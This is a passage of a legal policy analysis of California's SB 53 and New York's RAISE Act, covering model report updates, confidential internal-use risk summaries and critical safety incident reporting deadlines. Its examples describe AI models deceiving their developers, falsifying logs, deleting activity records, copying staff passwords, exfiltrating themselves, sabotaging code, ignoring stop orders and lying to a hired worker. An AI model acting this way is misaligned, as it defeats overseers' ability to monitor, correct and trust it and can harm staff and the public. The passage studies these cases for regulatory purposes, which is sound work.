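OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework never uses the words "substantially modified". The closest it comes is a passage on updating model reports, which it equates with California's transparency reports. OpenAI promises to update a report, after a new risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risk "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

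- further training after the initial run materially changes what the model can do;
- the way OpenAI uses the model, or builds it into other systems, materially increases the risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

This is broader than the state laws, because a serious incident could lead to an update even if the model stayed the same. But the promise covers only models subject to the European Union's AI Act.

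OpenAI has also committed to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. It also "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed.

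It is doubtful whether this satisfies item 6, because OpenAI explains when it will update a report for European purposes but not how much a model must change before it publishes a new one for California. OpenAI could argue that the passage describes its approach to both, but that argument will be harder to make under New York's law, which demands detail.

#### Google's approach

Google looks at changes in capability. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provided for a risk assessment when a new model was first deployed externally and dealt with later versions separately. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, introduced "material capability change assessments". These help Google decide whether a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performance improvements, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member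 of the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The post welcomes the clearer process but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The two approaches could lead to different results if an update made a model more inclined to deceive its users but no better at deception or anything else. A comparison of capabilities might show no material change. OpenAI's wording could still cover the update, because the new deceptive behaviour might undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

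#### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses the statutory phrase. It would require developers to publish a system card at deployment and update it "if models are substantially modified", as Anthropic explained when it released its Frontier Compliance Framework. The proposal does not define how much change is substantial, but it suggests that a company might meet the duty by revising its existing card instead of writing a new one. That would be enough under SB 53 and the RAISE Act if the company published the revised card, with all the required information, by the time it deployed the modified model.

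### Four cases

In the simplest case, a developer that trains a new frontier model and offers it to customers owes a report by the day they get access. The main doubt is whether the model counts as a frontier model. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks, Fortune reports. That reasoning would not work under either act. Both treat every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train as a frontier model, and cover no others, regardless of how well a model performs or whether its developer sells a better one.

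A model released in 2025, before the laws took effect, probably needs no report in California until its developer substantially modifies it. The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the model, which suggests that deployment is a single event. The state could argue that a company deploys a model for as long as it keeps the model available, but this argument is weak because a company could never publish a report before a deployment that had already happened.

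In the second case, a developer gives a released model further training in programming, and the model becomes much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. On any sensible reading, such a large increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks makes the modification substantial. A new report is due when the developer offers the retrained version to customers, but not while only its own staff are using it.

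Gradual change is harder to judge. A model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks when the developer publishes its report. Five updates might then add eight percentage points each, bringing it to 60%. Each update could look minor compared with the previous version, although the total change is large. Neither act specifies whether the developer must compare a new version with the previous version or with the version in the last report. Comparing it with the version in the last report makes more sense, because otherwise the report becomes less accurate with every update. OpenAI's six-monthly check looks at changes since the last update, which should pick up a gradual increase.

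The third case is a weakened safeguard. Many developers protect their models with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. If a developer switches one off, the model's weights stay the same, but customers may get help that the classifier used to block. The risk could rise suddenly and sharply, but it is uncertain whether switching off a classifier counts as modifying the model.

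Removing the classifier probably does not require a new report unless the developer's framework treats a change in safeguards as a substantial modification. The developer could argue that a frontier model is the thing it trained, and that a classifier is other software. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, because it distinguishes a frontier model from "other software" used in combination with it. The state could respond that the New York State Senate's text defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include the classifier. The text also defines model weights separately, as parameters in a frontier model, so a model may be more than its weights. On balance, the developer has the better argument. The change might not count under Google's test of capabilities, because the model itself has no new capabilities. OpenAI's promise might cover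 the change for models subject to the EU act, if removing the classifier materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risk.

The answer changes if the safeguard is part of the model, as when developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Removing those refusals normally means training the model again, which modifies its weights. The modification would probably be substantial if the refusals had prevented the model from helping with a biological weapon.

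In the fourth case, the developer changes nothing, but independent researchers publish convincing evidence that a model already on sale deceives its users and hides the deception from its developer. The original transparency report concluded that the model did neither. Both states require a new report only when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the new findings do not require one. The developer may still have to reassess the model if its framework promises this.

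A developer that retrains the model to stop the deception may have to publish a new report with the corrected version, because "substantially modified" covers changes that make a model safer as well as changes that make it more dangerous. It owes no new report if it leaves the model alone. The incentive to do so is probably small for a company that already writes a system card for each major release, but the rule still produces less information about an unfixed model than about a corrected one.

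In New York, DIGIT could issue a regulation requiring developers to update a report after serious new evidence, which seems to fall within its power to add publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 gives no comparably broad rulemaking power to the state agency that oversees it, so California would probably need to amend the statute.

### Changing a system card after release

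Developers can revise a system card at any time. Neither act requires them to date the changes, explain them or keep earlier versions of the card online. The 30-day rule for frameworks has no equivalent for transparency reports.

Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, the new version included a changelog that recorded a 10 July update to the section on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds information on the web. ConductAtlas gives no legal reason for the update. The law does not seem to have required it, since BrowseComp measures a general ability and the update was to the document, with no reported change to the model.

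ConductAtlas counted 251 changed sentences in the card, many with corrections to spacing, punctuation or page layout, and saw no apparent change to the safety findings. But it notes that both versions were PDFs whose text it could not compare, so its assessment is weak evidence that every other edit was cosmetic. The changelog is more useful because it directs readers to the section that Anthropic changed.

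A revision of a Google Gemini model card, dated 7 August 2026, was even smaller. ConductAtlas found that one sentence out of 70 had changed, in a list of Google's latest model cards, and again mentions no legal reason. The text about the model's risks did not change. Anyone who saw only that the page had been revised might have wrongly assumed that Google had reconsidered the model's safety.

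## What must the state be told about risks from models used inside the company?

In both California and New York, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer has another schedule, and the public does not see them. Neither law specifies what an assessment must examine, how often a developer must carry one out, or what the summary must contain.

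### Why in-house use matters

A developer must issue a transparency report only when it makes a model available to someone else. Before that, its staff may use the model for months to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect that the models used inside a company will usually be more capable than those it sells, and think the gap may grow as companies use AI to speed up their research.

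In-house models may also run with fewer safeguards, especially when testers want to see the most a model can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an in-house test in which researchers had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity.

The duty to send summaries also covers models already on sale, because it applies to all of a developer's frontier models. A company might sell a model while also letting it work on the company's own code, with wider access than any customer would give it. Staff could then see misaligned behaviour that no customer has reported, even though the public version has the same weights.

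But the duty covers only the risk from in-house use. Neither law requires periodic summaries of the risks from customers' use. Suppose that in May, two months after release, staff find that the model hides its mistakes from the engineers who check its work. If the developer assesses whether this could lead to a catastrophe through the company's own use of the model, it must include that assessment in its next summary. It need not send the state a summary if it assesses only whether the same behavior could cause a catastrophe at a customer's power plant.

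### California's schedule and submission channel

Section 22757.12(d), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. On that schedule, the first summaries would have been due around the end of March 2026. A developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and inform Cal OES in writing, without needing the agency's consent. The act doesn't define "reasonable". Reporting every six months might be reasonable for a company that seldom changes the models its staff use, but would be harder to defend for one that introduces a new model every few weeks.

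The developer must communicate its schedule "with written updates, as appropriate". This most naturally means it must tell Cal OES if the schedule changes. The phrase could also require the developer to update its last summary when new evidence makes that summary out of date, but this reading fits the grammar less well. The developer can therefore usually wait until the next summary to report new evidence, unless the evidence reveals a critical safety incident, which has its own reporting deadline.

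Developers submit the summaries through a secure online portal, which also accepts incident reports. The next section of the code, also on Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to protect the summaries and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. They are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see state documents.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries of risks from internal use. The agency and the attorney general may share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not cover the summaries, and neither does the annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027.

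The omission does not clearly forbid sharing, since an official in another agency might have a specific need to know. But officials would have no express authority to send a worrying summary to a federal agency. State legislators also have no express way to obtain the summaries, but they can still question companies directly, as they did at a committee hearing described in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

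### New York's schedule and deadlines

Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law uses the same basic wording, but a developer that wants a different schedule must get DIGIT's agreement. DIGIT can therefore refuse a yearly schedule, whereas Cal OES could only dispute it as unreasonable.

New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The National Law Review reports that, under DFS guidance, summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. The summaries for 2027 are therefore due on 30 April, 30 July, 30 October and 30 January 2028. Because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it is unclear whether a developer also owes a summary that month for the last quarter of 2026. The National Law Review advises companies to confirm which reporting period applies.

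These dates would allow a developer that finished an assessment on 4 January 2027 to wait almost four months, until 30 April, before telling DIGIT about it. By then the developer might have released the model.

DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to use what it learns. The New York State Senate's text allows DIGIT to send summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. DIGIT's annual report, due starting in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. DIGIT could use the report to describe a pattern across several companies' summaries, provided that doing so did not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

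The New York text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from the state's freedom of information law any report on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The reference is probably left over from California's act, which puts this duty in the same section as the framework and the transparency report. A court would more likely apply the exemption to the summaries, as the legislature plainly intended, especially since section 1422 requires a mechanism for submitting them "confidentially", but a journalist could argue that the exemption covers nothing.

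### Does a developer have to make an assessment at all?

The statute requires a developer to summarise any assessment it makes, and its three-month interval applies to the summaries. This is less than Governor Hochul's office described in September 2026, when it said that developers would "file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

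Any obligation to assess these risks comes from the developer's framework. Item 10 covers the risk from in-house use, and item 4 covers the decision to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must carry out any assessment it promises under either item.

A framework probably couldn't just state that the company doesn't assess catastrophic risk from in-house use. A document with no protocol for assessing these risks would hardly fit SB 53's definition of a framework, and New York's demand for detail would make such a statement even harder to defend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did describe SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk, and "whether" suggests that the statement would be allowed, but the committee's analysis isn't law.

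It would probably be enough, though, for a developer to promise one assessment of each model before its staff begin using it widely. After sending the state a summary of that assessment, it might have nothing more to send for a year, even if staff had since given the model access to far more of the company's systems. Neither law requires a developer to report that it made no assessments in a given quarter, so if no summary arrives, the state can't tell whether the company assessed nothing or failed to report.

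The duty is also broader in that the internal-use summary, unlike a transparency report, covers "any" assessment, not only those made under the framework. If a research team tested whether an in-house model might sabotage the company's security software, and judged how much damage that could do, its work would count even if the framework never mentioned such tests. A reassuring result would count too, because the provision on the submission channel refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk. When informal work becomes an assessment is less clear. An engineer's message to colleagues about one odd result probably doesn't qualify, but a written analysis of what the result means for the company's risk probably does.

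### How detailed must a summary be?

California does not list what internal-use summaries must include, although it lists four things that the form for reporting a critical safety incident must include, such as the date and a short description. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page quotes the statutory duty and links to the portal, but sets no standard for the summaries' length or content.

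Suppose a developer runs 200 trials to see whether its in-house programming agent would plant a hidden flaw in the company's software, and the agent does so in three. The developer could write in its summary, "We assessed the risk of sabotage by programming agents and judged it to be low." It could instead name the model, describe the trials, report the three failures and explain which safeguards would catch a hidden flaw. Both summaries might meet the duty as written, but officials could check the reasoning only in the second.

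The main limit on the short version is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers both confidential and public statements. A summary that mentioned only a low risk could be misleading if the three failures had seriously alarmed the developer's own experts. Leaving out the failures would be easier to defend if the experts had good reasons to think the safeguards would work.

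The requirement to keep redacted material for five years applies only to published documents, so neither law expressly requires a developer to keep the assessment that a confidential summary is based on. A careful company would keep the assessment anyway, as evidence that its summary was accurate.

### The incentive to assess less

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company's duty to report to the state depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for that assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. For example, the company could avoid having to tell the state about sabotage by never looking for it.

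They give no example of a developer cutting back its assessments for this reason, and the incentive may be modest. The summaries are confidential, and a bad result doesn't oblige the developer to stop using the model. Developers have their own reasons to find out whether an in-house agent might damage their systems or leak their secrets. The incentive is probably strongest for optional work outside the framework, which a company can drop without breaking any promise. Lawyers might also advise researchers to record their results without drawing conclusions about catastrophic risk, so that the work doesn't count as an "assessment".

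Arnold and Llerena propose several remedies for transparency laws in general. The two states have already adopted some of them.

| Proposal | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for risk assessments | None | None in the act |
| Periodic reporting that does not depend on a model's release | Yes, on a schedule the developer can set | Yes, on a schedule DIGIT can refuse to change |
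| Power for an agency to make detailed reporting rules | No general power | Yes |
| Power to investigate and obtain missing details | None in the reporting provisions | None in the reporting provisions |
| Sharing with officials who can act on the information | No express power to share summaries | DIGIT may share summaries with other government bodies |

The case for periodic reporting comes partly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which has argued that regular reports save time and avoid the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. However, periodic reporting doesn't stop companies from skipping assessments, because a company can report on time every quarter and still have examined very little.

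Minimum requirements would address that problem directly. A law could, for example, require an assessment whenever staff gave a model substantially more access or autonomy, and specify the risks the assessment must cover. DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to say what a summary must contain, but its power to order new assessments is less certain. In California, either change would probably need new legislation.

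Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company suffers because it looked for problems. That would reduce the incentive to avoid looking, but it would make it harder for officials to follow up a serious finding at a particular company.

### Why the summaries are secret

The earlier version of SB 53 relied more on publication. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener presented public disclosure by the largest AI companies as the core of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the September switch to confidential summaries among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and other business groups, including the California Chamber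 of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The case for secrecy is reasonable. An assessment of an unreleased model may reveal a company's product plans to competitors. It may also describe how the model got past a monitoring system, which could help someone attack the company before it has fixed the weakness. Staff may write more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published. Arnold and Llerena, who want more disclosure to governments, also think companies need clear assurances about confidentiality.

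Legislators could have met these concerns without complete secrecy by requiring developers to publish their assessments of in-house use with the redactions that SB 53 already allows in other documents. The public would then have known at least that an assessment existed and what kind of information the company had withheld. Outside experts could also have checked the published parts for errors. Arnold and Llerena point out that such experts, most of them outside government, were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach.

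Keeping summaries from other parts of government is harder to justify. The federal government has more expertise in national security than a state emergency agency, and it can protect secrets. Arnold and Llerena call it "confusing" that some state laws restrict sharing the information most likely to matter for national security. New York's approach largely addresses this criticism because DIGIT can share a summary while keeping it from the public.

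### Filings in 2026 and voluntary risk reports

Almost nothing is publicly known about the summaries that developers sent to California in 2026. The Cal OES page describes how to submit one, but doesn't give the number received or name the companies that filed. California's first annual report is unlikely to add this information, because it has to cover only critical safety incidents. A company could disclose that it had filed, or publish its summary, because the confidentiality rules bind the state and not the developer. New York's duty had not yet begun.

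The public can learn more from the risk reports that some developers publish voluntarily, such as those under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers can question a report's reasoning, compare it with earlier reports and notice if the company stops publishing them. But the developer decides which risks to cover and when, and it can stop publishing unless it has committed to the reports in its SB 53 framework. A developer that publishes may also attract more criticism than a competitor that publishes nothing, as Arnold and Llerena note.

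A developer could submit its public risk report as its internal-use summary if the report covered every relevant assessment, because neither law requires the summary to contain nonpublic information. The confidential channel is more useful to the state when the developer uses it to explain what it left out of the public report, such as the details of an unfixed weakness.

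## Which incidents must be reported, and how quickly?

Every frontier developer, large or small, must tell the state when a "critical safety incident" involves one of its frontier models. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours, which can start before the developer is sure that an incident has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, so only reports of the fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer, can warn officials before harm occurs.

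The duty to report incidents does not depend on a release, unlike the duty to publish a transparency report. It covers frontier models that only the developer's staff use and frontier models that went on sale before either law took effect.

### The four kinds of incident

California's definition, in AGORA's copy of the act, covers:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
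2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches it almost word for word.

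The first kind requires both a breach and an injury. If hackers copy a model's weights in March and nobody is physically harmed, there is no critical safety incident. If someone then uses the stolen model in September to shut down a hospital's ventilators and a patient dies, the theft has resulted in a death and the developer must report it. One victim is enough, and the injury can apparently be minor, because the definition omits the word "serious", which both acts use elsewhere. Misuse of a model whose weights the developer has published would not normally count, since downloading them is authorised.

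The second kind is the only one that property damage alone can satisfy. It requires harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) but does not specify how much harm must occur. The natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50. But if a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed 12 people before doctors contained it, the state could argue that those deaths were harm from the same risk. A developer might also argue that an unforeseeable disaster does not qualify, because the term "catastrophic risk" covers only foreseeable risks. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since it would excuse companies from reporting the most surprising disasters.

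Neither act defines "loss of control", the main element of the third kind. That kind would cover an agent that ignored an order to stop and opened a valve at a chemical plant, burning one worker. It would not cover the same agent wiping a bank's records if nobody was hurt, although the second kind might apply if the loss exceeded $1 billion. A model that follows its instructions but makes a fatal mistake, such as miscalculating a dose, is harder to classify, because the developer could reasonably call that an error by a model still under control.

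### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth kind has five elements, and the developer has to report an event under it only if all five are present.

The model must first use deceptive techniques. Neither act defines the term, but a model that falsifies a log or gives a false account of its work would surely meet this condition. Openly refusing an instruction would not, because it involves no deception.

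The deception must also target the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. That lie falls outside the definition because it targeted the worker. So does lying to customers, unless the model also deceives its developer.

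The third element is that the model uses the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A customer's own monitoring system doesn't count. The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, which is difficult to establish in a model, though one sometimes appears in its written reasoning. An attempt is probably enough, because the definition doesn't require the model to succeed.

Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The committee gives the example of an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for the new version. The exemption would apply if the researchers designed the experiment to see whether the model would do this. Without the exemption, the more thoroughly a developer tested for deception, the more test results it would have to report.

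The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means the deception. If a developer is testing how well a model writes software and the model falsifies its results to get past the monitors, the exemption should not apply. Open-ended tests are harder to classify, because a developer that gives a model unusual freedom to see what happens might say afterwards that it was looking for deception, among other things. Records made before the test would help show whether it was. This question could matter for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an in-house test.

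Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Most disputes are likely to concern this element. A programming agent might skip a slow check and record that the software passed it. This could meet the first four elements, but it would be hard to connect to more than 50 deaths. Another agent might switch off its activity log, use an engineer's password to copy itself to an outside server, and report that it had been doing routine work. That would be much stronger evidence of increased catastrophic risk, because evading a developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe.

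Many cases would fall between these two. Suppose an agent falsifies 40 log entries in a month, all about trivial matters, after staff have told it that they rely on the logs to check its work. No single false entry is dangerous, but together they undermine the developer's judgement that the model is safe if that judgement assumed, in part, that monitoring would catch any serious misconduct.

The definition also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. It could be the risk in the developer's last assessment or the risk from the same model if it did not deceive. Under the first reading, a developer whose assessment already assumed occasional deception might have nothing to report when the model deceived it. The word "demonstrates" also seems to require more than a suspicion. The developer usually holds the only logs, so it is the first to judge whether an event qualifies,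 and neither act requires it to record why it decided that one did not.

### The three deadlines

California's rule, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). It requires a report to DIGIT within 72 hours of either of two events:

- a "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred;
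- the developer learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

The earlier of the two events should start the clock. A developer might argue that the word "or" between them lets it choose the later one, but that would make the second trigger pointless. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* supports the earlier date, since it says developers must report any time they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The statutory test is a little stricter than that description because it depends on whether the facts were sufficient for a reasonable belief, so a company cannot gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

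The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after becoming aware of it. According to Route Fifty, Governor Hochul proposed allowing 15 days, as California does, and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders got both the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test restored. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert on the Wiley law firm's website, lists the 72-hour rule among the act's marked differences from California's law.

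When a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states also give the developer 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the reason for this rule in its July 2025 analysis. At that time, the bill sent incident reports to California's attorney general, and the committee doubted that this office could respond quickly enough to an emergency. Its draft required disclosure "as soon as practicable" and within 24 hours at most. The final act kept only the 24-hour limit.

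Alerting law enforcement does not replace the report to the state. Although California's 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, a developer would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES after alerting law enforcement, according to the committee's September analysis. New York's text has the same structure, so its 72-hour report is presumably still due too.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it may leave out some dangerous events. The first three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened, so for those the rule concerns the danger of further harm. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. If nobody had yet released the weapon or been harmed by it, this would not clearly fit any of the four kinds, and neither act would require the developer to call the police.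 A responsible company would call them anyway, and other laws might require it to.

### How the deadlines diverge

In the simplest case, a developer discovers an incident at 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027 and recognises at once that it qualifies and poses an imminent risk to life. It must alert a suitable authority by 9:00 on Tuesday 5 January, and report to DIGIT by 9:00 on Thursday 7 January and to Cal OES by Tuesday 19 January. New York's 72 hours include weekends, so an incident recognised at 17:00 on a Friday must be reported there by 17:00 on Monday.

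Recognizing an incident often takes longer. Suppose that at 9:00 on 4 January an engineer notices gaps in the activity records of a model that staff use to write software. The model's output attributes the gaps to a faulty disk. At 15:00 on Wednesday 6 January a colleague finds that the disk was working and that the model had deleted the records. The safety team then reconstructs what the model did during the gaps, and at 9:00 on Monday 11 January it concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

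| Deadline | Recognised at once | Recognised a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, if there is an imminent risk to life | 9:00, 5 January | 9:00, 12 January, if the developer discovers that risk only on 11 January |
| DIGIT | 9:00, 7 January | 9:00, 14 January, or 15:00, 9 January if the facts known on 6 January already supported a reasonable belief |
| Cal OES | 19 January | 26 January if "discovering" means recognising the incident, or 19 January if it means first noticing the event |

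New York's deadline could therefore fall on a Saturday, two days before the team reaches its conclusion. The developer could fairly argue that a reasonable belief has to cover every element of the definition, and that on 6 January it knew the model had deceived it but not whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the team learned on Friday that the model had been copying passwords during the gaps, the 72 hours might start then.

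California's deadline depends on what it means to discover an incident. A developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it knows that the event qualifies as one. This fits the wording, but it lets a slow investigation delay the report. The state could reply that a developer discovers an incident when it finds the event, regardless of how it later classifies it. Neither act specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so it is also unclear whether the reporting period can start when an engineer learns of the event or only when the staff who handle safety reports do.

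If California's deadline is read as late as possible and New York's as early as possible, the two reports would be due 17 days apart. A company that files in both states would find it awkward to use all that time, because once it had told DIGIT that it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, it would struggle to persuade California that it had not discovered one. DIGIT may also pass incident reports to other government bodies, so Cal OES could hear of the incident from New York first.

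### What a report must contain

The two states require the same four things in their reporting forms:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

In the example above, the description could be two sentences: "A model that our engineers use to write software deleted records of its own activity and blamed a disk fault. During the missing periods it copied passwords belonging to four members of staff." The reasons would take more work, because the developer would have to explain why the model's behavior increased the risk of a catastrophe.

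Neither act requires the report to include what caused the incident, how likely it is to happen again, or what the developer has done about it. Officials could therefore receive a complete report about a model on sale without learning whether customers can still use the model.

Under both laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", so the update is optional. If the company discovers in February that the model had copied 300 passwords, it does not have to amend its first report. It would have to file a new report only if the discovery amounted to a separate critical safety incident, and it is not always clear whether a finding is a new incident or new information about an old one.

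New York could close this gap by regulation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) expressly allows DIGIT, when making rules, to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". DIGIT could require developers to send a follow-up report after, say, 30 days, with the cause and the remedy.

The option to amend also weakens an objection from industry. In a 2025 letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that California's 15 days left no flexibility for an investigation, because a company might not know all the facts by then. But the report doesn't require all the facts, and a developer can correct it later. The objection is stronger against New York's 72 hours, especially for the fourth kind of incident, where judging the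 risk may take longer than finding the deception. An early report might then turn out to concern a harmless software fault, but that seems tolerable because the form is short and confidential.

### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a critical safety incident, including customers, academic researchers and rival companies. Cal OES accepts reports from the public through the same confidential portal that developers use, and New York's law also requires a reporting mechanism open to the public. No deadline applies to reports from the public.

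The idea came from the California working group, which recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Users see things that a developer may miss, such as an injury at a factory where a model controls the equipment. But both states require officials to review developers' reports, while review of the public's reports is optional, so an agency could leave a user's report unread.

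Members of the public would also struggle to identify the fourth kind of incident. A user might notice deceptive output but would rarely know whether the model had also deceived its developer's monitors. The developer's employees might know, and in California some of them can report it to the state through a separate, protected channel.

Neither act requires officials to forward a report from the public to the developer. If they do, the report could give the developer enough facts to start New York's 72-hour reporting period. In California, the developer could still say that it had discovered only an allegation of an incident.

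California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. New York's act has no similar provision, but a developer could still report such incidents through the state's public channel, since nothing in the text restricts that channel to people outside the company.

### How the definition narrowed in 2025

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 would have required many more reports. The committee also proposed adding a fifth kind of incident in its analysis.

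| July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access to model weights, or modification or exfiltration of them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Same wording, but with a changed definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control that causes death, injury or damage to property | Damage to property alone no longer counts |
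| Deceptive techniques against the developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time (committee proposal) | Omitted |

The changed definition of catastrophic risk made the second kind narrower in most respects. The July bill covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so it could have reached thousands of linked frauds. It also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the act requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The definition became wider in one respect, because the casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

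According to the committee's September analysis, legislators limited some of the categories to actual harm "to address opposition concerns", but the analysis does not explain what those concerns were on this point. One practical argument for the change is that the July wording would have required a developer to report an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, even if the employee did nothing with it. Another is that reports of successful thefts would have given a state agency a record of security weaknesses that criminals and foreign governments would like to read. The business groups raised the same concern about the internal-use summaries.

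The state may now learn little from reports of the second kind of incident, because officials would probably hear about 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss anyway. Reports of the first and third kinds are more likely to be informative, since the victim may be a single person and the public may not know that an AI model was involved. For example, a hospital might attribute a death to equipment failure, while the model's developer can see from its logs that the model ignored a command. The state would then learn from the report what caused a harm it may already know about.

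The state loses much more in early warning. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, California's incident rule would not require the developer to tell the state government until the theft led to an injury. The working group had pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses as well as accidents, so that regulators and companies can act before the next accident. Of the four kinds of incident, only a model deceiving its developer can be a near miss, and the September version made that definition harder to meet too.

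The definition of an incident no longer fits the legislature's stated purpose well. In the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature describes incident reports as helping the government respond if dangerous advanced capabilities "emerge" in frontier models. The proposed fifth kind of incident would have served this purpose by requiring a report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. Under the act as passed, a new capability is not an incident, even if it alarms the developer. New York's legislators included a similar finding in their own bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, but adopted California's narrower list of incidents.

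DIGIT might be able to restore some of what California removed, since the text on Public.Law lets it consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A rule on stolen weights or newly crossed thresholds seems to qualify. A developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents companies must report, but DIGIT could answer that it was asking for additional information without changing the definition of an incident.

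## Did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 have to be reported?

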